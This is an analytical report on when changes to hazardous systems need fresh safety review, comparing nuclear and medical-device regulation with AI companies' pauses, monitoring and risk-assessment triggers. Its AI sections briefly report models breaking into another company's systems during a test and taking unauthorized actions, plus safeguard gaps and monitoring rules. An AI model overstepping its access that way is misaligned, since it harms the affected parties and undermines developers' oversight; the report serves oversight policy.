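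Physical checks have limits too. A readiness review would probably not have prevented the failure at San Onofre, because the tubes wore down only after months at power.

### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets developers of AI-enabled medical devices avoid submitting a new application for every update. The developer writes a predetermined change control plan, specifying the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for such plans in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

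Under the guidance, the developer should describe the planned modifications and set out a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, and testing and releasing the new version. The protocol should state the results the new version must achieve. The developer should also assess the benefits and risks of the modifications, both separately and in combination.

A plan for hypothetical software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow the developer to retrain the model on scans from more hospitals. The new version must find at least 95 per cent of the strokes in a set of scans kept out of training and perform no worse for any listed group of patients. If it finds 96 per cent and meets the other conditions, the developer may release it without another submission but must keep a record of the tests. The plan does not cover the release of a version that finds only 93 per cent.

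A change that let the software detect brain tumours as well would fall outside the plan, however good the results, because the FDA reviewed the software for strokes. The developer would have to assess that change under the ordinary rules, which require a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The developer also cannot lower the 95 per cent requirement on its own, because changes to the plan generally need FDA approval.

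An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps nurses and other non-specialists capture usable ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and later highlighted the manufacturer's use of a predetermined plan for future changes.

The idea can also be useful where the FDA does not require it. In *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs*, Bradley recommends that laboratories decide in advance which AI updates they expect and how they will check each kind. A laboratory would document minor changes, retest the system after moderate ones, and fully or partly revalidate it after major ones. Retraining on fresh data of the same kind might need only a check against the original requirements, while retraining on data from a new patient population would need much more testing. Bradley grades a change by its effect on the model's behaviour, so changing one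 confidence threshold could require more testing than a large retraining run that hardly affects the results.

Bradley would also have laboratories record their reason for classing any change as minor. The NRC lacked such records when it tried to reconstruct Edison's screening at San Onofre. Updates by an outside supplier are harder to control, because the laboratory remains responsible for validation but may not learn that the model has changed. Bradley therefore advises requiring advance notice in the contract and checking that the supplier gives it.

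Approving changes in advance removes most of the waiting without letting the developer choose its own test afterwards. The NRC's 2026 proposal on calculation methods has the same structure. Both approaches work only if the approved test detects the problems that matter. The stroke software, for example, could pass every test in its plan and still fail on scans from a new machine that nobody had thought to include.

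### Holds by AI developers

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a hold the company imposed after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters on any task where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload separately. Some resumed under new controls, and others needed further changes.

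OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. On 7 August it had determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it applied its strictest security requirements to work involving it. Many Astra workloads were still paused when OpenAI published the account. Safety and alignment research moved to the new, more secure environments first.

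OpenAI's new monitoring system automatically alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. They should pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The teams should therefore pause when in doubt, whereas under section 50.59 the operator needs an amendment only if it can reasonably conclude that a change meets a criterion. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers.

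Anthropic disclosed its own holds two weeks later. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own, and stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most training had resumed by September, but some high-risk training environments were still on hold pending manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work.

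These restarts resembled a DOE readiness review in that work resumed piece by piece as its safeguards became ready. The companies set their own conditions for restarting and decided when they had met them, although both brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to study the incidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

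Anthropic's next hold did not follow an incident. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the extra time had already helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems. The company had also put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

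As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. This is meant to keep a new model from immediately speeding up work on its successor. Amodei recommended that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Unlike the postponed training run, this hold has a clear, recurring trigger, the completion of a new frontier model.

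### How much delay a hold produces

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that postponing the training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates this delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues meanwhile, and the postponed run can use whatever the researchers learn, so the company recovers much of the lost time.

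A repeated wait has a larger effect. The group's median estimate is that if Anthropic kept the 14-day rule throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months and about three and a half to five months, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain. Those for the longer wait also rest on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model.

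Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a six-week delay could erase a good part of one company's lead while hardly changing when the technology arrives. The estimate also doesn't measure how much safer the 18,000 repairs will make the next model, and making it safer was the stated purpose of the delay.

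### The cost of waiting and the temptation to call a change minor

A rough calculation shows how strong an operator's incentive to avoid a review can be. Let *c* be the cost of a month's delay, *t* the number of months the review takes, *q* the chance that somebody later discovers a wrong classification, and *F* the penalty. An operator that considered only these costs would gain by calling the change minor whenever

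*c* × *t* > *q* × *F*.

If delay costs $2 million a month, a review takes a year and the chance of discovery is one in ten, the penalty for skipping the review would have to reach $240 million to remove the financial incentive. Halving the review time or doubling the chance of discovery would halve that figure. The calculation leaves out the operator's honesty and the damage a bad change can do to the operator, as happened to Edison, which avoided a long review of its steam generators and lost the plant.

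For AI companies, much of the harm from delay comes from falling behind competitors. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called a "real competitive cost". It did so without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. A legal requirement on all of them would reduce this harm, since no company would lose ground to a domestic competitor by waiting. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", in a passage quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

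Outsiders have little chance of discovering whether a company has kept a voluntary hold. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date for the training run, and that the company alone decides when its security work is good enough. The post accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company's October share prospectus also disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

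The same post identifies a weakness in the 14-day rule. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt, and Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. The exemption is sensible, because delaying safety work would defeat the purpose of the wait. But a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more capable, and a team in a hurry would have a strong incentive to call it safety research. Anthropic must also decide when an updated model advances the frontier enough to start the 14 days. It could follow the rule and still rarely wait if it released a series of small improvements and judged each one too minor to count.

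## What periodic reviews and inspections catch

Like Anthropic's 14-day wait, any trigger works only if somebody recognises a change. A review on a fixed date does not depend on that.

### What change triggers miss

Ageing is the clearest case, because pipes corrode and cable insulation turns brittle without anybody proposing a change. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes international standards for nuclear safety, has issued advice on ageing since the 1990s. By August 2024, about a third of the world's operating nuclear plants had run for more than 40 years, and about two thirds for more than 30 (IAEA, 2024).

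An old hazard can also turn out to be worse than people thought. The unexpected tube vibration at San Onofre gave new information about similar steam generators elsewhere, even though nobody had changed them. A new estimate of flood heights can likewise undermine a safety analysis. The Department of Energy's rule on inadequate safety analyses would require a review, but only after somebody connected the new information with the old calculation.

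Other changes never reach the people who decide whether a new safety review is needed. At Millstone, unloading the whole core had become routine, and at Flixborough the works engineer left and the company did not replace him. The British regulator, ONR, expects operators to check that the plant matches its safety case, for instance by walking round it (*Periodic Safety Review (PSR)*, 2022).

### How permitted changes add up

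A plant can also lose much of its safety margin through changes that are each acceptable. Under the guidance on section 50.59, one change may use up a tenth of the remaining margin to the legal dose limit, and the next change starts from the new dose. If the original margin is *M*, then after *n* changes of the maximum size the plant has

*M* × 0.9ⁿ

left. Ten such changes leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent of the original.

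Suppose an accident would give control room staff a dose of 1 rem, and the limit is 5 rem. The first change may add up to 0.4 rem without needing approval for the dose increase, and each later change may add slightly less. After ten changes that each use the full allowance, the dose is about 3.6 rem and the margin has shrunk from 4 rem to 1.4. Most real changes use far less, and for many accidents a lower guideline value would stop the increases sooner. But the 50.59 test has no separate limit on the total increase.

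If engineers measured every change against the plant as the NRC first licensed it, all the changes together could use no more than a tenth of the original margin, or 0.4 rem. But they would be comparing each proposal with a plant that no longer exists. With periodic reviews, engineers can keep measuring each change against the current plant, and every few years somebody adds up the combined effect of the changes.

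Adding up doses is easier than spotting how several changes together affect shared equipment. For example, several projects might each connect a small extra load to the same emergency generator, and each load might look harmless to the team responsible for it. The paperwork also deteriorates, and ONR warned in 2022 that numerous changes can make it difficult to identify the design basis.

### The ten-yearly safety review

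Many countries require a periodic safety review of each nuclear plant. IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) describes this as a comprehensive review of all important aspects of safety, typically every ten years. The IAEA has since sent member states a draft revision for comment, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, under which the first review should take place about ten years after a plant starts up. These reviews are in addition to the routine checking of modifications.

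The IAEA chose a ten-year interval because a lot is likely to change within a decade. Safety standards and methods of analysis develop, modifications accumulate, experienced staff leave, and the plant's surroundings may change. A longer gap could delay the discovery of important problems, or leave nobody who worked on the last review available for the next one. The interval is based on a judgement about the pace of change in the nuclear industry, so it should not be applied to an industry that changes faster.

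The operator carries out the review after agreeing with the regulator on its scope and the standards it will use. The IAEA divides the work into 14 "safety factors", including the plant's design, the actual condition of its equipment, ageing, the analysis of accidents and outside hazards, staffing and safety culture, and emergency planning. The operator then makes a global assessment of all the findings, because two weaknesses that are tolerable separately may be serious in combination. The whole review should take no more than three years.

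The review uses current standards, so an old plant that never changed could fall well short of them without ever needing approval under section 50.59.

Britain's licence condition on periodic review does not specify an interval, but the regulator, ONR, expects no more than ten years between reviews unless the operator has a robust justification (*Safety cases*, June 2026). European Union law sets the same maximum for member states. In ONR's typical programme, the operator has a plan about two years before it submits the review. ONR gives its view about a year after the submission, and the operator finishes the remaining work within about three years of the submission.

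When the review finds a shortfall against modern standards, ONR expects the operator to estimate the risk, deal first with the shortfalls that contribute most to it, and make every improvement that is reasonably practicable. A major shortfall requires immediate action, whether or not the review is complete. If the operator finds that it cannot justify running the plant for another ten years, it needs an adequate safety case for the present and a strategy for reaching a safe shutdown.

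Small changes can add up over ten years, so the 2022 guide also called for interim reviews every one to three years. These should consider the number and significance of modifications, as well as changes to the organisation. ONR merged that guide into the 2026 one, which it says does not fundamentally change the standards it expects. An operator may spread most of the work over the decade through continuous review, but ONR still wants the ten-yearly review at the end. In 2022 it argued that separate reviews of separate topics are unlikely to show that the whole plant will be safe for the next ten years.

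A review of this kind can still be poor. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent inquiry, severely criticized the aircraft's safety case. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at the manufacturer's site. ONR reproduces his list of faults common to bad safety cases as a warning to its inspectors. Some safety cases describe an old aircraft as designed and ignore its age. Some come from consultants who may never have seen the aircraft. Auditors tend to check how the document was produced instead of its substance.

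### Continuous oversight and licence renewal in the United States

The United States does not require a review every ten years. Instead, the NRC stations inspectors at each plant, sends visiting teams, and imposes new requirements when a problem emerges. The IAEA accepts such alternatives if they are broad, frequent and rigorous enough. It also sees an advantage in them, since an operator can deal with problems as they arise and avoid having to make many repairs at once.

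Licence renewal is the nearest American equivalent of a periodic safety review, but it covers much less. When the NRC wrote its renewal rule in 1991, it decided it had no reason to reassess a plant's whole licensing basis. The applicant has to show that it will manage the effects of ageing, mainly on long-lived parts that work without moving, such as pipes. The NRC concentrates on these because their condition is harder to monitor than a pump's or a motor's. Each renewal can add up to 20 years to a licence. Nearly all operating American plants have had one, which allows them to run for up to 60 years, and several have had a second, which raises the limit to 80.

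The NRC's July 2026 package would double the maximum renewal term to 40 years. A plant now in its first renewal period could then apply to run until it was 100 years old, and a plant in its second could apply to run until it was 120. The NRC's current guidance on ageing covers only the first 80 years, so applicants who wanted to run a plant longer would have to consider whether the guidance left gaps.

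The proposal would also let the owner of a new plant apply for renewal at any time during the first 40-year licence. At present, operators must wait until a licence has no more than 20 years left, unless the NRC grants an exemption. If an owner obtained permission in year 5 to run until year 80, the renewal review would be 75 years old when the licence ended. Under the present rules, the longest such gap without an exemption is about 40 years.

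The NRC justifies the change by arguing that operators have shown they can handle ageing. Most American reactors have passed 40 years, and the agency says its inspectors have confirmed that operators find and resolve ageing problems in time. It can still impose requirements after a renewal if something new emerges. The agency also never meant the 20-year cap to be permanent. In 1991 it described the cap as "a useful opportunity to validate and reassess" what it knew about ageing, and said it might revisit the cap after gaining experience.

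But that experience covers plants 40 or 50 years old, and the NRC proposes to apply it to plants 80 years old or more. In the same proposal's discussion of how far applicants may rely on risk models, the agency warns that new forms of degradation may appear and known ones may advance faster than expected. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC's chairman hoped the Commission would review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

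Longer renewal periods would make the oversight between renewals more important, and the NRC is reducing that oversight. In March 2026 the Commission voted for changes that, together with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security, cut baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent. NRC staff called this the most substantial change to the oversight process since it began. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says the changes were made because the plants' performance has improved since 2000 and because inspections in several areas took a lot of time and produced very few findings. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors, who will take over some of the work of visiting teams.

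The small number of findings may mean that the plants have few problems or that inspectors are missing them. The team that visited San Onofre in 2009 accepted everything it sampled.

The NRC has gone further with security. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that inspections of how plants control and account for nuclear material will take place "as needed" instead of every three years. These inspections will then have the same weakness as reviews that depend on a trigger, because somebody must first see a need for them. The NRC is also retiring its inspection procedure for changes to security plans.

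### How long a missed change goes unnoticed

A simple model shows how triggers and audits work together. It is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from any real plant. Suppose that changes needing review arrive evenly through the year, that a trigger catches a share *p* of them at once, and that an audit takes place every *T* years. If the audit is complete, it finds every change that the trigger missed. A missed change is equally likely to have happened at any time between two audits, so it waits *T*/2 on average. Averaged over all changes, including those caught at once, the delay is

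(1 − *p*) × *T*/2.

If a trigger catches 90 per cent of changes and a complete review takes place every ten years, the average delay is six months, but the changes that the trigger misses wait an average of five years.

Real audits take samples. Let *s* be the probability that an audit finds a particular unreviewed change. It then takes 1/*s* audits on average to find it. The first comes after *T*/2 on average and each further one adds *T*, so the mean wait is

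*T*/2 + *T*(1/*s* − 1) = *T*(1/*s* − 1/2).

| Time between audits | Chance that an audit finds the change | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Certain | 5 years |
| 10 years | 9 in 10 | 6.1 years |
| 1 year | Certain | 6 months |
| 1 year | 1 in 2 | 1.5 years |
| 1 year | 1 in 4 | 3.5 years |
| 6 months | 1 in 4 | 1.75 years |

Yearly audits that each have only a one-in-four chance of finding an unreviewed change take 3.5 years on average to find it, compared with 6.1 years for thorough reviews held every ten years. Making the yearly audits more thorough helps slightly more than holding them more often. Doubling each audit's chance of finding the change cuts the average wait to 1.5 years, while doubling the number of audits cuts it to 1.75.

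The quality of the trigger still matters most when changes are numerous. If a site makes 100 changes a year that need review and the trigger catches 95, five are missed. If each of those waits 3.5 years for review, the site has 17 or 18 unreviewed changes in place at any time. A trigger that caught all 100 would leave none, however bad the audits were. For ageing, however, *p* is close to zero, so detection depends almost entirely on the audits.

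The model overstates the value of frequent audits because it treats each one as an independent chance to find a problem. If every team samples in the same way, later teams will probably miss what the first one missed. NRC inspectors missed the omissions in Edison's evaluation in 2009 and again in 2012. A rarer review that uses a different method may find what many similar audits have missed, which is a good reason to keep a ten-yearly review alongside annual ones. The model also measures only time, so it doesn't account for the fact that one dangerous change can matter more than 17 trivial ones.

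### Field evidence on inspections

The best evidence that inspections improve safety comes from ordinary workplaces, where injuries are common enough to count. California's regulator randomly chose some workplaces in high-injury industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the regulator had not inspected, using records from 1996 to 2006 and measuring injuries by workers' compensation claims.

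According to *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the US Department of Labor's review of the study of the same title, injuries fell by an average of 9.5 per cent after an inspection, relative to the comparison group, and the cost of claims fell by 26 per cent. The researchers found no effect on sales, employment or the firms' chances of survival.

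In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) compared the analysis to that of a clinical trial. The Department of Labor was more cautious and rated the evidence as "moderate". The regulator had picked workplaces at random, but the researchers did not have the full list it picked from, so they assembled the comparison group themselves. That group may have included some workplaces that the regulator selected but inspectors decided not to visit. The two groups had similar injury records and trends before the inspections, so the inspections probably caused at least part of the fall in injuries.

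The same researchers later studied a federal programme for workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, in which OSHA also allocated some inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent. This is close to the California result, which makes both more believable.

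They also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces differently. The best method was to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, but visiting the workplaces expected to have the most injuries did nearly as well. This is an argument against inspecting every site at the same interval when a regulator has few inspectors.

What inspectors look for may also matter. The research organisation RAND studied California's rule that employers must have an injury prevention programme, and found that injuries fell by 20 per cent at workplaces where inspectors had cited a breach of the rule's specific requirements (reported in Medical Xpress, 2012). These workplaces were not a random sample, and injuries at some may have fallen anyway after an unusually bad year. RAND found no evidence that the rule had reduced the state's rate of workplace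 deaths.

Older, less rigorous estimates suggest that an OSHA inspection leading to a penalty cut injuries by about 15 per cent in the early 1980s but by only about 1 per cent in the 1990s. The effect evidently depends on the period and the programme, so a figure of 9 per cent from one may not apply to others.

None of this shows that inspections prevent rare disasters. By a rough calculation, researchers would need about 1,850 accidents in the uninspected group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 9 per cent fall in accidents at the usual level of statistical significance. If one plant in 1,000 has a serious accident each year, they would have to follow uninspected plants for about 1.85 million plant-years. Inspections that reduce cuts and falls also may not reduce explosions, since the causes may have little in common.

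These studies compare inspection with no inspection, or one way of choosing sites with another, but none compares triggered review with periodic review. A regulator could make that comparison by randomly assigning similar sites either to more frequent audits or to a stricter duty to report changes. Independent engineers would later search both groups of sites thoroughly for changes that nobody had reviewed. Counting those changes would let the regulator compare the two approaches without waiting for accidents.

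### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An audit is of little use if the auditor has a reason not to report the findings. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories there needed a pollution audit each year, and they normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

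Under the normal arrangement, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit, although the true level was often higher. Auditors under the new arrangement reported far fewer non-compliant factories as compliant, and the factories responded by polluting less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the choice of auditor mattered compared with the source of payment or the repeat measurements. A second person can also remeasure pollution, but it is harder to arrange a similar check on a judgement about whether a change was material.

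AI companies face a trade-off in choosing auditors. Outsiders may not be able to see the most sensitive information, while a company's own staff can examine it with less risk of a leak but their independence is more open to doubt. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) discuss auditors who report to the board instead of the managers whose work they check. They argue for a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists, but they have not tested this arrangement.

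Gomez and colleagues also recommend different intervals for different subjects. Findings about a company's decision-making stay valid for a relatively long time, but findings about a model go out of date quickly as people discover new ways round its safeguards. When Gomez and colleagues wrote, developers were releasing major models roughly every 110 days. Even a complete annual audit would find a missed change an average of six months after it was made, by which time the developer would probably have released another model.

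## What prompts a new risk assessment inside AI companies

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit on AI safety in Seoul, and these frameworks contain their rules for when a changed model needs a new risk assessment. The rules use four kinds of trigger: growth in computing power, elapsed time, a measured rise in capability, and a new deployment. Each company applies the test to its own changes, as a reactor operator does under section 50.59, but the AI company also writes the test and can rewrite it.

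*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Most of the companies describe important steps, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", so an outsider often cannot tell whether a company has kept a commitment.

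### Compute, time, capability and deployment

A trigger based on computing power is the easiest to apply early, because developers plan how much a training run will use before it begins. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever "effective compute" more than doubled. This measure counts improvements in algorithms as well as computing power.

A time trigger catches improvements that nobody has measured. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how the frameworks have changed, quotes the 2024 framework of the South Korean company Naver, which aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold. A capability trigger can also be a single test score. The coding company Magic set one at 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

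Deployment is now the main trigger for a new risk assessment at OpenAI. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, calls for an assessment of every frontier model the company plans to release. It also calls for one when OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys an existing model, such as by publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. This rule for existing models is close to the reactor idea of comparing a change with a baseline. An AI agent that OpenAI uses only internally needs an assessment if it substantially advances the capability frontier.

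Meta's 2026 framework also places its main restriction on release. If testing suggests that a model has crossed the "high" risk threshold, Meta will not deploy it externally without strong additional evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. xAI's June 2026 text applies acceptance criteria to each risk the company has identified. Both passages cover what a company does with the result of an assessment, but they give less guidance on when an old result is no longer valid.

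### Google DeepMind's test of a "material increase"

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model when it first deploys the model externally. It assesses a later version if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". An advantage of this test is that it applies whether the improvement came from a larger training run or from a later adjustment that used little compute.

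The objection to this trigger is that a developer may notice the jump too late. The trigger can apply only after someone measures the new version, and a team that tests it lightly may miss an increase that would have required thorough testing. Staff may also have been using the model for weeks before the scores are in. A developer can reduce this problem by running quick automated tests during training and setting the trigger well below the level it considers dangerous, but only if the tests can detect a material increase.

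AI companies often can't tell whether a new model is materially more capable than earlier ones. METR, an independent evaluator, measures models by how long a human programmer would need for the tasks a model can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader, GPT-5.2. However, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so it included GPT-5.2's estimate of about six. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest problems in the test, so METR had little evidence of where its abilities ended.

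A more basic objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. Ten extra points on a benchmark may represent a large advance or a small one. Without a common scale, a company must rely on somebody's judgement to decide whether there has been "a material increase in performance". It can still ask whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing that its predecessor could not, because that question doesn't require a common scale.

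Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has a similar timing problem. In version 2.0, it applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially. Version 3.0 dropped "can", so on a literal reading a model meets the threshold only after the acceleration has happened.

### How Anthropic moved from compute to the calendar

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes effective compute as a product. If *C* is the number of operations used in training and *A* is the factor by which better algorithms multiply their value, then

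*E* = *C* × *A*.

Suppose that each year a company doubles its training compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year and quadruples in about nine months. A trigger that counted only raw operations would take two years to register a fourfold increase, and by then effective compute would have grown 36-fold.

The weakness is *A*, which nobody can measure directly. A company has to estimate it from how well its models perform, so the trigger depends partly on the company's own tests. By version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more performant" on automated tests in risky fields, which it defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute. It also required one after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic said it used a time limit for these improvements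 because it did not yet have a more precise measure of their effect. The executive in charge of the policy could order an assessment at other times.

Version 3.0, in early 2026, replaced this arrangement with a risk report every three to six months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the reports give an overall picture of risk, including the threats Anthropic has considered, the evidence, its safeguards and a review of past decisions. A report on a whole company can consider how several models and safeguards work together, which an assessment of one model may miss. Outsiders can also check whether a report is on time much more easily than they can check for a fourfold increase in a quantity that only Anthropic can estimate.

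The drawback is that changes between reports are covered late. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July. With six months between reports and a month for writing each one, a model finished just after the cut-off could wait seven months to appear in a published report. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, so the August report could not have assessed either.

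Anthropic also publishes a separate document about each model's abilities and risks when it releases the model. But the two models above were in use inside the company without a release to prompt such a document.

### Why training compute has become a weaker guide

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, the figure at which some laws begin to apply. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high, so an outsider applying a compute threshold might have reviewed the right models only because of an overestimate.

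Kaplan's account comes from a company with an interest in how governments measure models, but other evidence supports it. METR, which saw Anthropic's internal figures on training compute, was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the recent acceleration in the company's progress. A trigger tied to the growth of compute would therefore not have detected that acceleration.

Industry-wide research points to the same shift. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI compared four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score on Epoch AI's own combined index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration came at about the time developers began putting more effort into reinforcement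 learning, a part of post-training.

Compute still has one advantage over every other trigger, in that a company can apply it before the model exists. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A planned run ten times larger than any before it is a good reason to prepare for a new assessment, although a run's small size no longer justifies skipping one.

### Changes that need little or no new training

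Fine-tuning, new tools, longer reasoning and weaker safeguards can all make a model more dangerous without a large training run. Some of these changes are easier than others for a trigger to detect.

Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights, so the developer at least knows that it has made a new version. But according to a footnote in OpenAI's framework, models that the company fine-tunes, distils (trains to imitate a larger model) or compresses from a model below its "high" capability threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This is sensible for compression, which usually makes a model less capable. It is less convincing for fine-tuning, which is often meant to make a model better at something, because a model just below the threshold needs only a small improvement to cross it.

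When a model gets new tools or reasons for longer, there may be no new version to alert staff to the change. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. If a company tests a model with modest computing power and its researchers then run thousands of copies for days, it has tested a different system from the one they are using. An assessment should record the tools and computing power as well as the model, so that staff can see when they have gone beyond what was assessed.

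Safeguards are the hardest case because they can fail without anybody deciding to change them. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material. The gap went unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the 186-page document by the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

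None of the four triggers would have caught this gap. It did not depend on more compute, a higher score or a new release, and a scheduled review helps only if it includes a check of the safeguards themselves. The gap resembles the potential inadequacies that contractors must report at Department of Energy sites, where discovering a fault in the old analysis is itself a trigger.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026

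METR has begun to review companies at times not tied to a release. Its first such review, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, was a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, with widely varying access.

Anthropic's February report concluded that the risk from automated AI research was low. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

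METR's October review of the August report's section on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was much lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither, and the conclusions did not change.

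The deepest review concerned the pace of research. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which Cotra summarises as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

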